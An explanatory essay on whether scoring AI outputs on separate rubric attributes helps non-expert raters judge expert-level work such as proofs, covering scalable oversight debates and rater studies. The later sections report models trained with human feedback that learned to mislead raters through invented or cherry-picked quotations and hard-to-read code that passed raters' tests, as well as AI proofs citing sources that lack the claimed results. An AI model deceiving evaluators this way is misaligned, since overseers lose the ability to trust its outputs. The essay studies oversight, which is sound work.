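# Why splitting quality into attributes may not help raters judge superhuman outputs

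## What does it mean to split quality into attributes?

People who judge AI outputs often give several scores instead of one. For example, they score an answer separately for clarity, completeness and correctness, and someone then combines the scores. Researchers in education and psychology studied this method long before language models existed (Yang, Chen et al., *JUDGMENTBENCH*, 2026). AI developers have since adopted it for both of the tasks that require judgments.

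Developers use judgments of output quality to evaluate models and to train them. Evaluation measures how good a model is, or which of two models is better. In one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those people's choices. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted scores. A person who judges outputs is a *rater*, and a language model that does so is a *grader*. A rater's mistake in an evaluation produces a wrong number, but a mistake in training does more damage because the model learns to produce more of whatever the rater wrongly approved.

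Raters make such mistakes even on ordinary material. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people online to fact-check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, with access to the web. Their verdicts matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine. Jain and colleagues warn that once AI systems exceed raters' ability to evaluate them, feedback may reward answers that look good but aren't.

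More careful human raters supplied the reference labels in that experiment, so somebody could still tell right from wrong. There may be nobody who can supply labels for a *superhuman output*, which is one better than the best available human judge could have produced. A non-expert, meaning a rater who could not have produced the output and does not know the right answer, has the same problem with much weaker outputs.

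### A twelve-page proof

Suppose a user asks a language model to prove a theorem, and the model returns twelve pages. A rater with an undergraduate degree in mathematics scores the proof on five attributes: format, clarity, whether the cited works exist, whether the theorem stated at the top is the one the user requested, and whether every step is valid. The last attribute is *correctness*, which means that the claims, steps and conclusions of an output are true or valid and don't just seem so.

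Real forms look much like this. In *ReasFlow*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes applied mathematics papers and had language models score its proofs out of 100: 10 points for formatting, 10 for addressing the requested problem, 10 for consistent assumptions and notation, 50 for logical correctness and 20 for the strength of the result.

Researchers carefully choose who marks proofs at this level. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, recruited 48 evaluators who had all at least taken PhD-level courses, and gave each of them only problems from the fields in which they publish. The rater with the twelve pages could not be matched to problems this way, because they have no research field. The study's marking took more than 1,000 hours, with two experts on each problem wherever possible and a third to settle their disagreements. Even specialists sometimes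 cannot decide. In *RMA* (2026), mathematicians who judged AI solutions to research problems in their own areas could answer "inconclusive" when they could not establish a specialised claim with reasonable confidence.

### One verdict, several scores or a checklist

That rater could give the proof 7 out of 10, or say that it is better than another proof. Either would be a *holistic judgment*, meaning one overall score or one choice between two outputs. On the five-entry form, the rater instead scores each *attribute*, or dimension of quality, separately. The same five attributes would work for almost any proof.

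A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a rater or grader uses to score an output. The list can be as general as the five-entry form, but many developers now write a new one for each task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria attached to a particular prompt. For the twelve-page proof, a task-specific rubric might include "shows that the bound in the third lemma does not depend on the dimension". The person who writes that criterion must already know something about how a correct proof should go.

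In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on scores from both general and specific lists, and the specific lists worked better. The general list was a fixed set of criteria such as "response contains correct information", while the specific lists had 7 to 20 items that a language model wrote for each question from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues also want a judge to be able to settle every item in isolation, without specialist knowledge. Such items are easy to write for the format of a proof, but it is much less clear how to write them for the validity of a proof nobody has seen before.

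### From several scores to one

Somebody usually has to turn the separate scores back into one number, because a training algorithm needs a single reward and a league table needs a single ranking. The default is to add or average them, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes, with weights where some criteria matter more. If $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is its weight, the total over $K$ criteria is

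$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total between 0 and 1, so scores remain comparable between tasks with long and short lists. Gunjal and colleagues score each item yes or no and give an "essential" item a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall has a weight of 0.9. They hold that factual correctness must outweigh style.

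Suppose we have two proofs of the same theorem. Proof A is elegant and easy to read, but a reversed inequality on page nine makes it invalid. Proof B is valid but badly written.

| Attribute | Weight | Proof A | Proof B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clarity | 15 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Real citations | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Requested theorem | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Validity of every step | 50 | 0 | 1 |

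With these weights, A scores (10 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 0)/100 = 0.50 and B scores (5 + 3 + 10 + 15 + 50)/100 = 0.83. With five equal weights the order flips, and A scores 0.80 to B's 0.74. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect compensation, since an output that misses a critical criterion can make up for it on easier ones. Weighting validity more heavily reduces compensation, but it doesn't help a rater who overlooks the inequality on page nine and enters a 1 for validity, because A then scores 1.00 under any weights.

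Compensation also occurs in real scoring. He et al. instruct their graders to give zero for correctness if a proof contains a single explicit error, but the proof can still earn the other 50 points. A Gemini 3 Pro grader gave one report, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero for correctness but 48 out of 100 overall. A GPT-5.1 grader gave the same report 38 of the 50 points for correctness and 81 overall.

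That disagreement was typical. Three graders marked eleven reports. On ten of them, their formatting scores were within one point of each other out of 10, but their correctness scores differed by 12 to 45 points out of 50. The all-or-nothing rule for errors widens those gaps, so they overstate how differently the graders read the proofs. Still, the total scores alone would not show that the graders agreed almost only on formatting.

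Some researchers avoid compensation by comparing other attributes only when the outputs are correct. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compare AI-written proofs on attributes such as conciseness and simplicity, but only where both proofs are correct. They had found that models that fail to solve a problem often write a wrong proof that looks elegant, and including such proofs would have raised weak models' quality scores. This method requires judging correctness before comparing anything else, which Petrov and colleagues made easier by choosing competition problems with known final answers.

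### What the split is for

Developers who split the score hope to direct raters' attention to attributes they overlook when forming an overall impression. For example, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that factual errors have little weight in overall scores. Developers also hope that raters will agree more, because two raters who both say "7 out of 10" may have valued quite different things, and a list of criteria leaves less room for private standards. A split score also records where an answer lost points. If the proof scores 0.50, the developer can see that it lost everything on validity and nothing on citations, and can check the validity score. Shan and Shao add that a developer who trains on rubric scores can choose which aspects of an answer to reward.

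Scoring answers on a rubric does not always produce a better overall ranking. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers and gave them 30 legal tasks, with answers that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks on an expert-written rubric and compared the answers to others in pairs. On average, the ranking from pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while the ranking from rubric totals had a correlation of 0.150. The pairwise comparisons also took less than half as long.

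However, the better answers were mostly longer. After a follow-up with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in the pairwise task. So the lawyers may have been rewarding length to some extent. The experiment also measured intended quality, not correctness. The rubric was still useful as a record, because a pairwise choice doesn't show why one memo beat another.

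### Recursive reward modeling

The hope that a split could help people supervise work beyond their own ability goes back at least to 2018. That year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind) proposed recursive reward modeling. This method starts with the reward model described above, trained on a user's feedback, and adds helpers.

The user first trains an agent $A_1$ to help with evaluation, a task narrow enough for the user to judge unaided. The user then trains a more capable agent $A_2$ by judging its outputs with $A_1$'s help. $A_2$ can in turn help train $A_3$, and so on. At each step, the helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent being evaluated.

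Their main example was a fantasy novel. A user who wants to train an agent to write one would have to read every draft in full, which is slow and expensive. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job concerns one aspect of the book and is easier than writing it, and most educated people could do it. A second example, closer to the twelve-page proof, was an AI-written research paper. An assistant would review whether the experiments were done properly, whether the paper was clear and novel, and whether it reported the results accurately. The slides for Leike's (2019) talk, *Scalable agent alignment*, list "proofs correct" as a separate item for assistants, next to "well-written" and "novel".

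The proposal depends on Leike and colleagues' explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They allowed for exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, but thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation of the answer. A written proof is such an explanation, so they would presumably have expected the assumption to hold for proofs.

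They also saw two ways the method could fail. First, the split has to cover every aspect of quality, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They suggested that one agent propose the split and another look for what it leaves out. Second, they did not know whether the mistakes of early helpers would grow as those helpers were used to train later agents.

The five-entry form includes the list from this proposal but not the assistants. In recursive reward modeling, a user who could not check a proof was supposed to get help with that item from an assistant whose training the user had been able to supervise. An undergraduate filling in the form alone has to judge the item without that help.

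No experiment since has settled whether the method works. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, discusses it alongside debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and models that score the separate steps of an argument. The review concludes that ranking the three for working AI agents would be premature. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that people could still read and understand what models produced, but that supervising models whose actions people no longer understand was an unsolved problem. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear-cut answers and had made little progress, although he was more optimistic about alignment in general than ever.

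### The two positions

One side holds that splitting the score does not help with the hardest part of rating, which is verifying that an expert-level answer is right. No rubric enables a non-expert to do this. A rater who cannot tell whether a proof is valid when giving it one overall score still cannot tell when validity is scored separately.

Supporters of splitting quality into attributes accept that the rater may be unable to judge validity, but they value splitting because it separates what the rater can check from what the rater can't. The undergraduate may judge the citations and the statement of the theorem correctly, and a single overall score would mix those judgments with a guess about validity.

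## Why would correctness remain the bottleneck after the split?

The argument that correctness remains the bottleneck has four premises:

1. Strong outputs all score high on the easy attributes, so they differ mainly in correctness.
2. A separate question about correctness gives the rater no new evidence about it.
3. Correctness does not break down fully into parts that the rater can verify.
4. In capable systems, polish is a poor guide to correctness.

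If all four premises hold, four of the undergraduate's entries for the twelve-page proof will barely distinguish it from other strong proofs, and the fifth will be mostly a guess. The first premise needs the most revision.

### What strong outputs have in common

The first premise describes a practical problem for developers who train models on rubrics. Once all of a model's answers satisfy a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer helps to tell better answers from worse ones. *RuACT* (2026) calls such criteria saturated and proposes sharing their weight with narrower ones. A language model writes these, and training keeps up to three that some current answers pass and others fail. For example, "clear" might share its weight with "defines every symbol before using it".

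Finer criteria bring back differences in the scores, but those for clarity only detect smaller differences in clarity. Finer criteria for validity would be more useful if the rater could tell which proofs met them. Better answers may also call for more demanding criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) refined rubrics for health questions by comparing pairs of answers. Slightly more of the refinements that broke a complex criterion into parts came from pairs of excellent answers (55.9%) than from pairs of good ones (44.1%).

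One objection to the first premise is that strong outputs still differ a good deal on the easy attributes. Petrov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were more concise in nearly every comparison. Citations also vary in quality. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems. About 30 expert mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions and flagged missing or faulty citations in more than half of the solutions. A non-expert could have caught some of these faults, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist.

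So strong outputs differ in more than correctness, and the premise is false if it denies this. But correctness still determines what an output is worth. Abouzaid and colleagues told their referees never to rate a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Poor exposition could keep a proof from getting the top grade, while a false lemma could get it rejected.

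### The same evidence, in smaller pieces

Giving validity its own entry on the form does not give the undergraduate the knowledge needed to judge it. They still have the same twelve pages and the same training as before. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that non-specialists cannot reliably say whether health advice is clinically appropriate, because they too lack the organised knowledge of the field that the judgment requires.

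Evidence can come from elsewhere, though, and some of it is easy to get. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether one language model could detect another's errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a model of the same size from a different family did this as well as a much stronger model. On TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions, stronger checkers did better. This is an objection to the second premise, since a rater could learn something about an answer without becoming an expert or hiring one. But the new evidence comes from the second model, and a rater who gives one overall score could use it just as well, so the premise still holds for the split itself.

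The third premise looks weakest for proofs, because a proof is valid only if every step is valid. Suppose a proof has a hundred steps and the undergraduate can verify 95 of them. If errors were equally likely at every step, the five unchecked steps would contain only 5% of the errors. Abouzaid and colleagues' referees instead found that the AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the result.

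In one of the ten problems, about weighted sums of coin flips, checking the easy steps would not have shown whether the proof was correct. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution reduced most of the problem to two lemmas, and the reduction appeared to be correct. But the sources it cited for the lemmas contained neither of them. The referees also noticed that a slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply a conjecture that was still open. An undergraduate could have checked every line of the reduction without knowing about this link to the conjecture.

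Partial knowledge still has some value. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can rule out heart disease. The paper derives a way to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such negative verdicts alone. This counts against the third premise when a question has a short list of possible answers and narrow specialists can each rule some out. The undergraduate has neither a list of answers nor a specialism, although they can check some aspects of a proof's correctness.

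### Why polish misleads

A rater who can't verify a proof may judge it by how it looks. When Petrov and colleagues dropped their rule of comparing only correct proofs, the five most accurate models' ratings for conciseness, light computation, simplicity and variety fell in 18 of 20 cases, while the other eight models' ratings rose in 26 of 32. Wrong proofs were often simpler because they skipped the hard part.

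Their results also give a reason to doubt the fourth premise. Among correct proofs, three of these four ratings were highest for one of the three most accurate models, and all four had correlations with accuracy between 0.2 and 0.4. So a model's general style gives a weak hint about its accuracy. But the undergraduate is judging a single proof and doesn't know whether it is correct. Petrov and colleagues did not test whether human readers are fooled, since language models did most of the judging.

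People with more expertise can also be too optimistic at first. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's attempts in an earlier First Proof round seemed likely to be correct until experts and others criticised it.

### What an approval is worth

A rater's approval is weak evidence that a proof is right if the rater also approves most wrong proofs. Suppose that 80% of a model's proofs are right, and that the rater approves 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong outputs that a rater approves is the *false approval rate*. Out of 1,000 proofs, the rater approves 720 of the 800 right ones and 140 of the 200 wrong ones. About 84% of the approved proofs (720 of 860) are right, compared with 80% if the rater had approved every proof unread.

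In general, if $p$ is the share of proofs that are right, $t$ the approval rate for right proofs and $f$ the false approval rate, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

This formula does not include the number of attributes on the form, so a split that leaves $t$ and $f$ unchanged leaves the 84% unchanged. An expert who also approves 90% of right proofs but only 20% of wrong ones raises the figure to 720/760, or about 95%.

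The result also depends on what share of the proofs are correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) assembled 16 of the refereed First Proof solutions, of which 3 were correct and 13 contained at least one error. With so few correct proofs, even a proof that the expert approved would be only slightly more likely to be correct than not.

| Who approves | Right proofs approved | Wrong proofs approved | Approved proof is right, if 80% are right | Approved proof is right, if 3 in 16 are right |
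|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, unread | 100% | 100% | 80% | 19% |
| Non-expert | 90% | 70% | 84% | 23% |
| Expert | 90% | 20% | 95% | 51% |

For a given share of right proofs, only the ratio of $t$ to $f$ matters. A strict rater who approved 45% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones would match the expert's 95%. In the comments on his 2022 essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike considered it much more important to avoid accepting bad work than to avoid rejecting good work, because a developer can make up for the rejected good work with more computing power. The undergraduate could be stricter too, but that would help only if the proofs they newly reject are wrong more often than the ones they still approve.

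### What the split can still improve

A split can make the total less noisy, give correctness its proper weight and direct the rater's attention. Each of these can change $t$ and $f$, but only under certain conditions.

Averaging reduces noise if the errors in the separate scores are independent. If the errors are also equally large, the weights used earlier for the five attributes (10, 15, 10, 15 and 50) reduce the random error in the total to about 56% of the error in a single score. Most of the remaining error comes from the validity score, because it has half the weight.

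Reducing noise may not make approvals more reliable unless the rater also raises the bar for approval. Suppose the rater approves a proof when their overall impression clears some bar, and the noise in that impression follows a bell curve. If the false approval rate is 70%, a typical wrong proof clears the bar. Halving the noise without moving the bar would lead the rater to approve over 99% of right proofs but also 85% of wrong ones, and only 82% of approved proofs would be right. If the rater then raises the bar until 90% of right proofs pass again, the false approval rate falls to about 41%, and about 90% of approved proofs are right.

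That improvement assumes that chance alone determines which wrong proofs the rater approves. If the rater cannot see the error in a proof, they will approve the proof on every reading, and averaging will not help.

Correcting the weights changes the approval rates when the rater noticed an error but high scores on other attributes outweighed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for the failure. Suppose the rater had noticed the error in 40 of the 140 wrong proofs that got through. Under this rule, the 100 whose errors the rater missed would still get through, and an approved proof would be right about 88% of the time. The rule can also lower $t$ if the rater mistakes unfamiliar steps for errors.

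Gunjal and colleagues want to weight correctness above style, and they also want no item to require specialist knowledge. These aims conflict for the twelve-page proof, because correctness deserves the most weight and only a specialist can judge it.

Directing attention lowers the false approval rate when the rater could recognise an error but was not looking for it. The reversed inequality on page nine may be such an error, since an undergraduate knows how inequalities work. Although a separate question adds no evidence, it can make the rater use evidence they already had, which is an exception to the second premise. A separate question would not have helped with the lemma about coin flips, because recognising that problem took knowledge of the field.

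### Is checking easier than producing?

For years, people have disputed Leike's assumption that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. He repeated it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he argued that people could leave most alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) to AI and focus on evaluating it. If he is right in general, a non-expert's difficulty with proofs might be an exception or temporary.

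John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argued that people who buy expert work rarely verify it in the way this assumption suggests. He thinks that in most cases the buyer could have done the work themselves, is buying a standard product, or only needs something that will look good to other non-experts. When buying expert work does succeed, he mostly credits standardisation and other experts who notice bad work. For example, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work.

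This describes the undergraduate's position well. They could not have written the proof, and a proof of a new theorem is not a standard product, so they can judge it only by appearances.

Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that the argument proves too much, since Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and Apple still sells good ones. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, explained that such cases work because the result is often easy to check even when the engineering is not. For example, anyone could see that astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives similar examples, including a completed sudoku and a working website.

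These replies succeed where a product visibly works or fails, but a false lemma on page seven of a prose proof causes no visible failure. If the model also supplied a version that proof-checking software accepted, the software's result would give the undergraduate visible evidence of correctness, although they would still need to know that the formal statement matched the theorem.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, defended the assumption against Wentworth in the comments on Leike's 2022 essay. He named mathematics as the most obvious field in which evaluating is much easier than producing, even without formal statements. The First Proof results support him when the evaluators are experts. Two mathematicians took four to five months to solve one of the problems, while the referees graded all 39 AI solutions, each up to twelve pages long, within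 five days.

But every referee was an expert in the relevant field, and becoming an expert takes effort. Another commenter on Leike's essay estimated that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. The undergraduate lacks the knowledge that makes checking easy for an expert.

Wentworth also made a counting argument against Christiano. Of all the ten-page documents that would look good to a reviewer, only a tiny fraction would actually be good, because being good is an additional, complicated condition. Christiano answered that this would apply equally to documents written by people, and that it ignored the reviewer's skill. He thought it was obviously wrong that skill at evaluation makes no difference until it is almost perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement.

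Christiano is right about that crux in the proof example. The expert in the table approves one wrong proof in five, yet their approval raises the probability that a proof is right from 80% to 95%. The number of possible documents is also weak evidence about a model that does not pick documents at random. If 80% of its proofs are right, most of the ones that look right are right. However, training on the undergraduate's approvals would reward seven in ten wrong proofs, so the share of right proofs might fall below 80%.

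Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), arguing that most of the goods in his house were worse than they needed to be in ways he had not noticed when he bought them. Commenters objected that his opponents had claimed only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. Buyers can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to build one. Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to block delegation if it is both necessary and hard to verify. For the twelve-page proof, validity is such a property. The commenters' distinction is sound, but checking the proof may still be too hard for the undergraduate, even if it is easier than finding it.

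In his more promising reply, Christiano conceded that fooling people is easier than doing good work in short evaluations, but expected good work to become easier once evaluations are long and equally well-informed critics help the evaluator by pointing out flaws. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of AI models based on a similar idea. One model answers a question, and another tries to show that the answer is wrong by pointing to a specific error, such as a counterexample to a lemma. Other models judge that claim, and if they disagree, people decide whether it holds up, so nobody has to certify the whole answer.

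This reply is an objection to the third premise, and it works for some wrong proofs. In another solution to the coin-flip problem, the referees found an explicit counterexample to a key lemma. The undergraduate probably could not have found it but might well have confirmed it by calculation. If critics supplied an error the rater could confirm for half of the wrong proofs that the rater would otherwise approve, the false approval rate would fall from 70% to 35%, and an approved proof would be right about 91% of the time.

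Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer may survive criticism because the critics missed the error. Their rankings of models stayed consistent when weaker models took the human role, which is encouraging, but stable rankings do not show how many wrong answers survived.

People also may not make good use of the help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged a language model's outputs with different kinds of assistance. Structured assistance gave them no overall advantage over simply consulting the model in either study, including the second, where participants could search the internet freely and had extra time to check facts.

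## Do raters judge correctness better when asked about it separately?

Asking raters about correctness separately gets them to think about it, but there is little evidence that it makes their judgments more accurate. Few researchers have compared separate correctness ratings with overall quality ratings on outputs they knew to be right or wrong. More often, researchers have asked people directly whether an output was correct and counted the errors those people missed.

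### Ten kinds of error

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by four language models. One group of paid online workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance, a refusal to answer or a factual mistake. A second group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by their own standards.

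Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall scores from the error marks. If $e_k$ is 1 when a text has error $k$ and 0 otherwise, the predicted score is

$$\text{overall} = b_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{10} b_k e_k,$$

so $b_k$ is the number of points that error $k$ costs. Refusals cost the most, and factual errors cost much less. This favours splitting the score, because a text could make a false claim and still get a good overall score, whereas a separate question would at least record the claim.

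However, the error marks were unreliable. Several crowdworkers judged the same 200 pairs of texts, and their agreement (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.94 on refusals to 0.64 on factual errors. Noise in the marks for a type of error pulls its estimated effect on overall scores towards zero. The people giving overall scores may therefore have cared more about false claims than the estimate implies, and may have reacted to some that the people marking errors missed.

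Raters also cite correctness in the later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human choices between AI answers and the raters' reasons for them. In a keyword count, 49.4% of the choices had a reason related to correctness, about as many as for coherence (49.5%) and more than for length (31.2%). So raters who give one overall verdict don't simply forget about correctness, although they may still misjudge it.

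After marking errors from the list, the crowdworkers gave an overall score. Those scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than scores from people who had never seen the list. This is the effect on attention that supporters of splitting hope for.

### The halo effect

A correctness score is only useful as a separate score if the rater's opinion of the rest of the answer doesn't influence it. The influence of an overall impression on the scores for individual attributes is called the *halo effect*.

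Hosking and colleagues found signs that a flaw in one attribute lowers raters' marks for others. As an attention check, they sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. If a recipe for sloe gin appears under a question about mending a bicycle, the recipe is irrelevant, but it is as true as before and no more repetitive or self-contradictory. Only its marks for relevance and faithfulness to the request should get worse.

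Those marks did get worse, and the marks for repetition, refusal and formatting stayed about the same. But crowdworkers also marked the mismatched texts as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though they had been told that a correct but irrelevant response should still pass on factuality. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers formed a quick opinion of the whole response and then expected to find errors in it.

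Raters can spot repetition and refusals just by reading the output, but checking facts takes more work. They may therefore rely on their overall impression most when they haven't checked the attribute. Some crowdworkers may instead have misunderstood the instructions and counted anything that didn't fit the request as false. In either case, their factuality marks partly measured relevance.

This weakens one of the benefits of splitting. The earlier figure of 56% for the random error left after adding up five scores assumed independent errors. If each pair of errors has a correlation of $r$ instead, and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1, the remaining share is

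$$\sqrt{r + (1-r)\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k^2}.$$

The squared weights sum to 0.315, so a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the five scores leaves 81% of the error. If one impression determined all five scores, the split would remove none of it.

Ratings of ordinary AI answers are consistent with a strong halo effect but don't prove one. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators to score answers on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. The scores for these two attributes correlated at 0.94, up from 0.85 in an earlier dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. But the same correlation could arise if annotators called answers correct because they liked them, and the analysis did not compare their scores with the truth.

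### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether style affects judgments of fact. They gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and had crowdworkers mark 1,500 texts. They also checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. The table gives the percentage of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

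| Style | Factual errors: crowd / authors | Repetition: crowd / authors | Irrelevance: crowd / authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 / 20.3 | 3.2 / 5.1 | 6.3 / 10.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 / 12.5 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 14.6 / 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 / 24.6 | 1.2 / 10.5 | 3.9 / 5.3 |

The assertive texts had the most factual errors, but the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Even if everything they marked was a real error, they caught at most 9% of the assertive texts with factual errors, compared with up to 57% of the cautious ones. The false approval rate for assertive texts was therefore at least 91%, even though the form asked about factual errors separately and told people to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

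The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style and were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The crowd's figures also appear to come from majority votes, which would exclude an error that only one person noticed. But these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as 2.2% against 24.6%.

The crowdworkers reported repetition in 1.2% of the assertive texts, while the authors reported it in 10.5%. Noticing the same item twice in a list takes no specialist knowledge, so here the crowdworkers were probably not reading closely enough.

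### Asking about accuracy on its own

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came closest to directly testing whether asking about correctness separately helps. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge. Some versions were correct, while others had factual errors, bad English or less detail. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

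In the first stage, 377 crowdworkers chose the better of two answers. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of $d$ points means an expected share of wins of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Correct answers of about 100 words scored 1091, and answers of the same length with several major errors scored 1025, so crowdworkers would prefer the correct answer only about 59% of the time. Correct answers of about 50 words scored 970, so crowdworkers would usually prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one.

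The errors were not especially hard to notice. Twenty people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs, and their judgments put the long correct answers 270 points ahead of those with major errors, which implies they would prefer the correct answer about 83% of the time.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4, which could already check some facts, judged significantly better, most of all on factual accuracy. The crowdworkers, who mostly weren't checking facts, did not improve significantly, though that doesn't rule out a small benefit.

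### After training on human feedback

In their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked raters to judge only one attribute of each output, whether it was correct.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Each task used 250 questions. The raters judged outputs from a model before and after training, without knowing which was which.

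| Task and training signal | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewards based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewards for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. The models' accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with invented or selectively chosen quotations. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and often passed the few tests that raters tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, false approvals rose much less.

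Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the training, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model could not have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. The code had also cut about a third of the programming problems short.

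Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment that used general preferences, but with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text made a large difference. In a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues said that many developers cut long inputs, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a rater too busy to read it.

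The critics are right that the experiment provides little evidence about how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead. A model that isn't given the relevant text has to make up an answer, and a reward model that isn't given it either will reward answers that sound convincing. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human part of the study, and these faults don't explain why the raters failed, since the raters had the passage. Even before the disputed training, when asked only whether answers were correct, they approved more than 40% of the wrong ones.

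### Newer models and students

Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. Two smaller studies tested whether students could judge what stronger models wrote about subjects the students were learning.

In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to compare how GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku answered ten questions about digital circuits. For each pair of answers, the students named the model they preferred, the model they thought correct, and whether the answers seemed consistent, wordy or confident. Every model was wrong on seven of the questions, but the students still called at least one wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgments.

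That is close to the 75% that random guessing would produce, since the students could choose the first model, the second, both or neither, and three of those four options are mistakes when both answers are wrong. The form may also have encouraged them to name a winner. Another weakness is that Thota and colleagues had a language model mark the answers against the official solutions.

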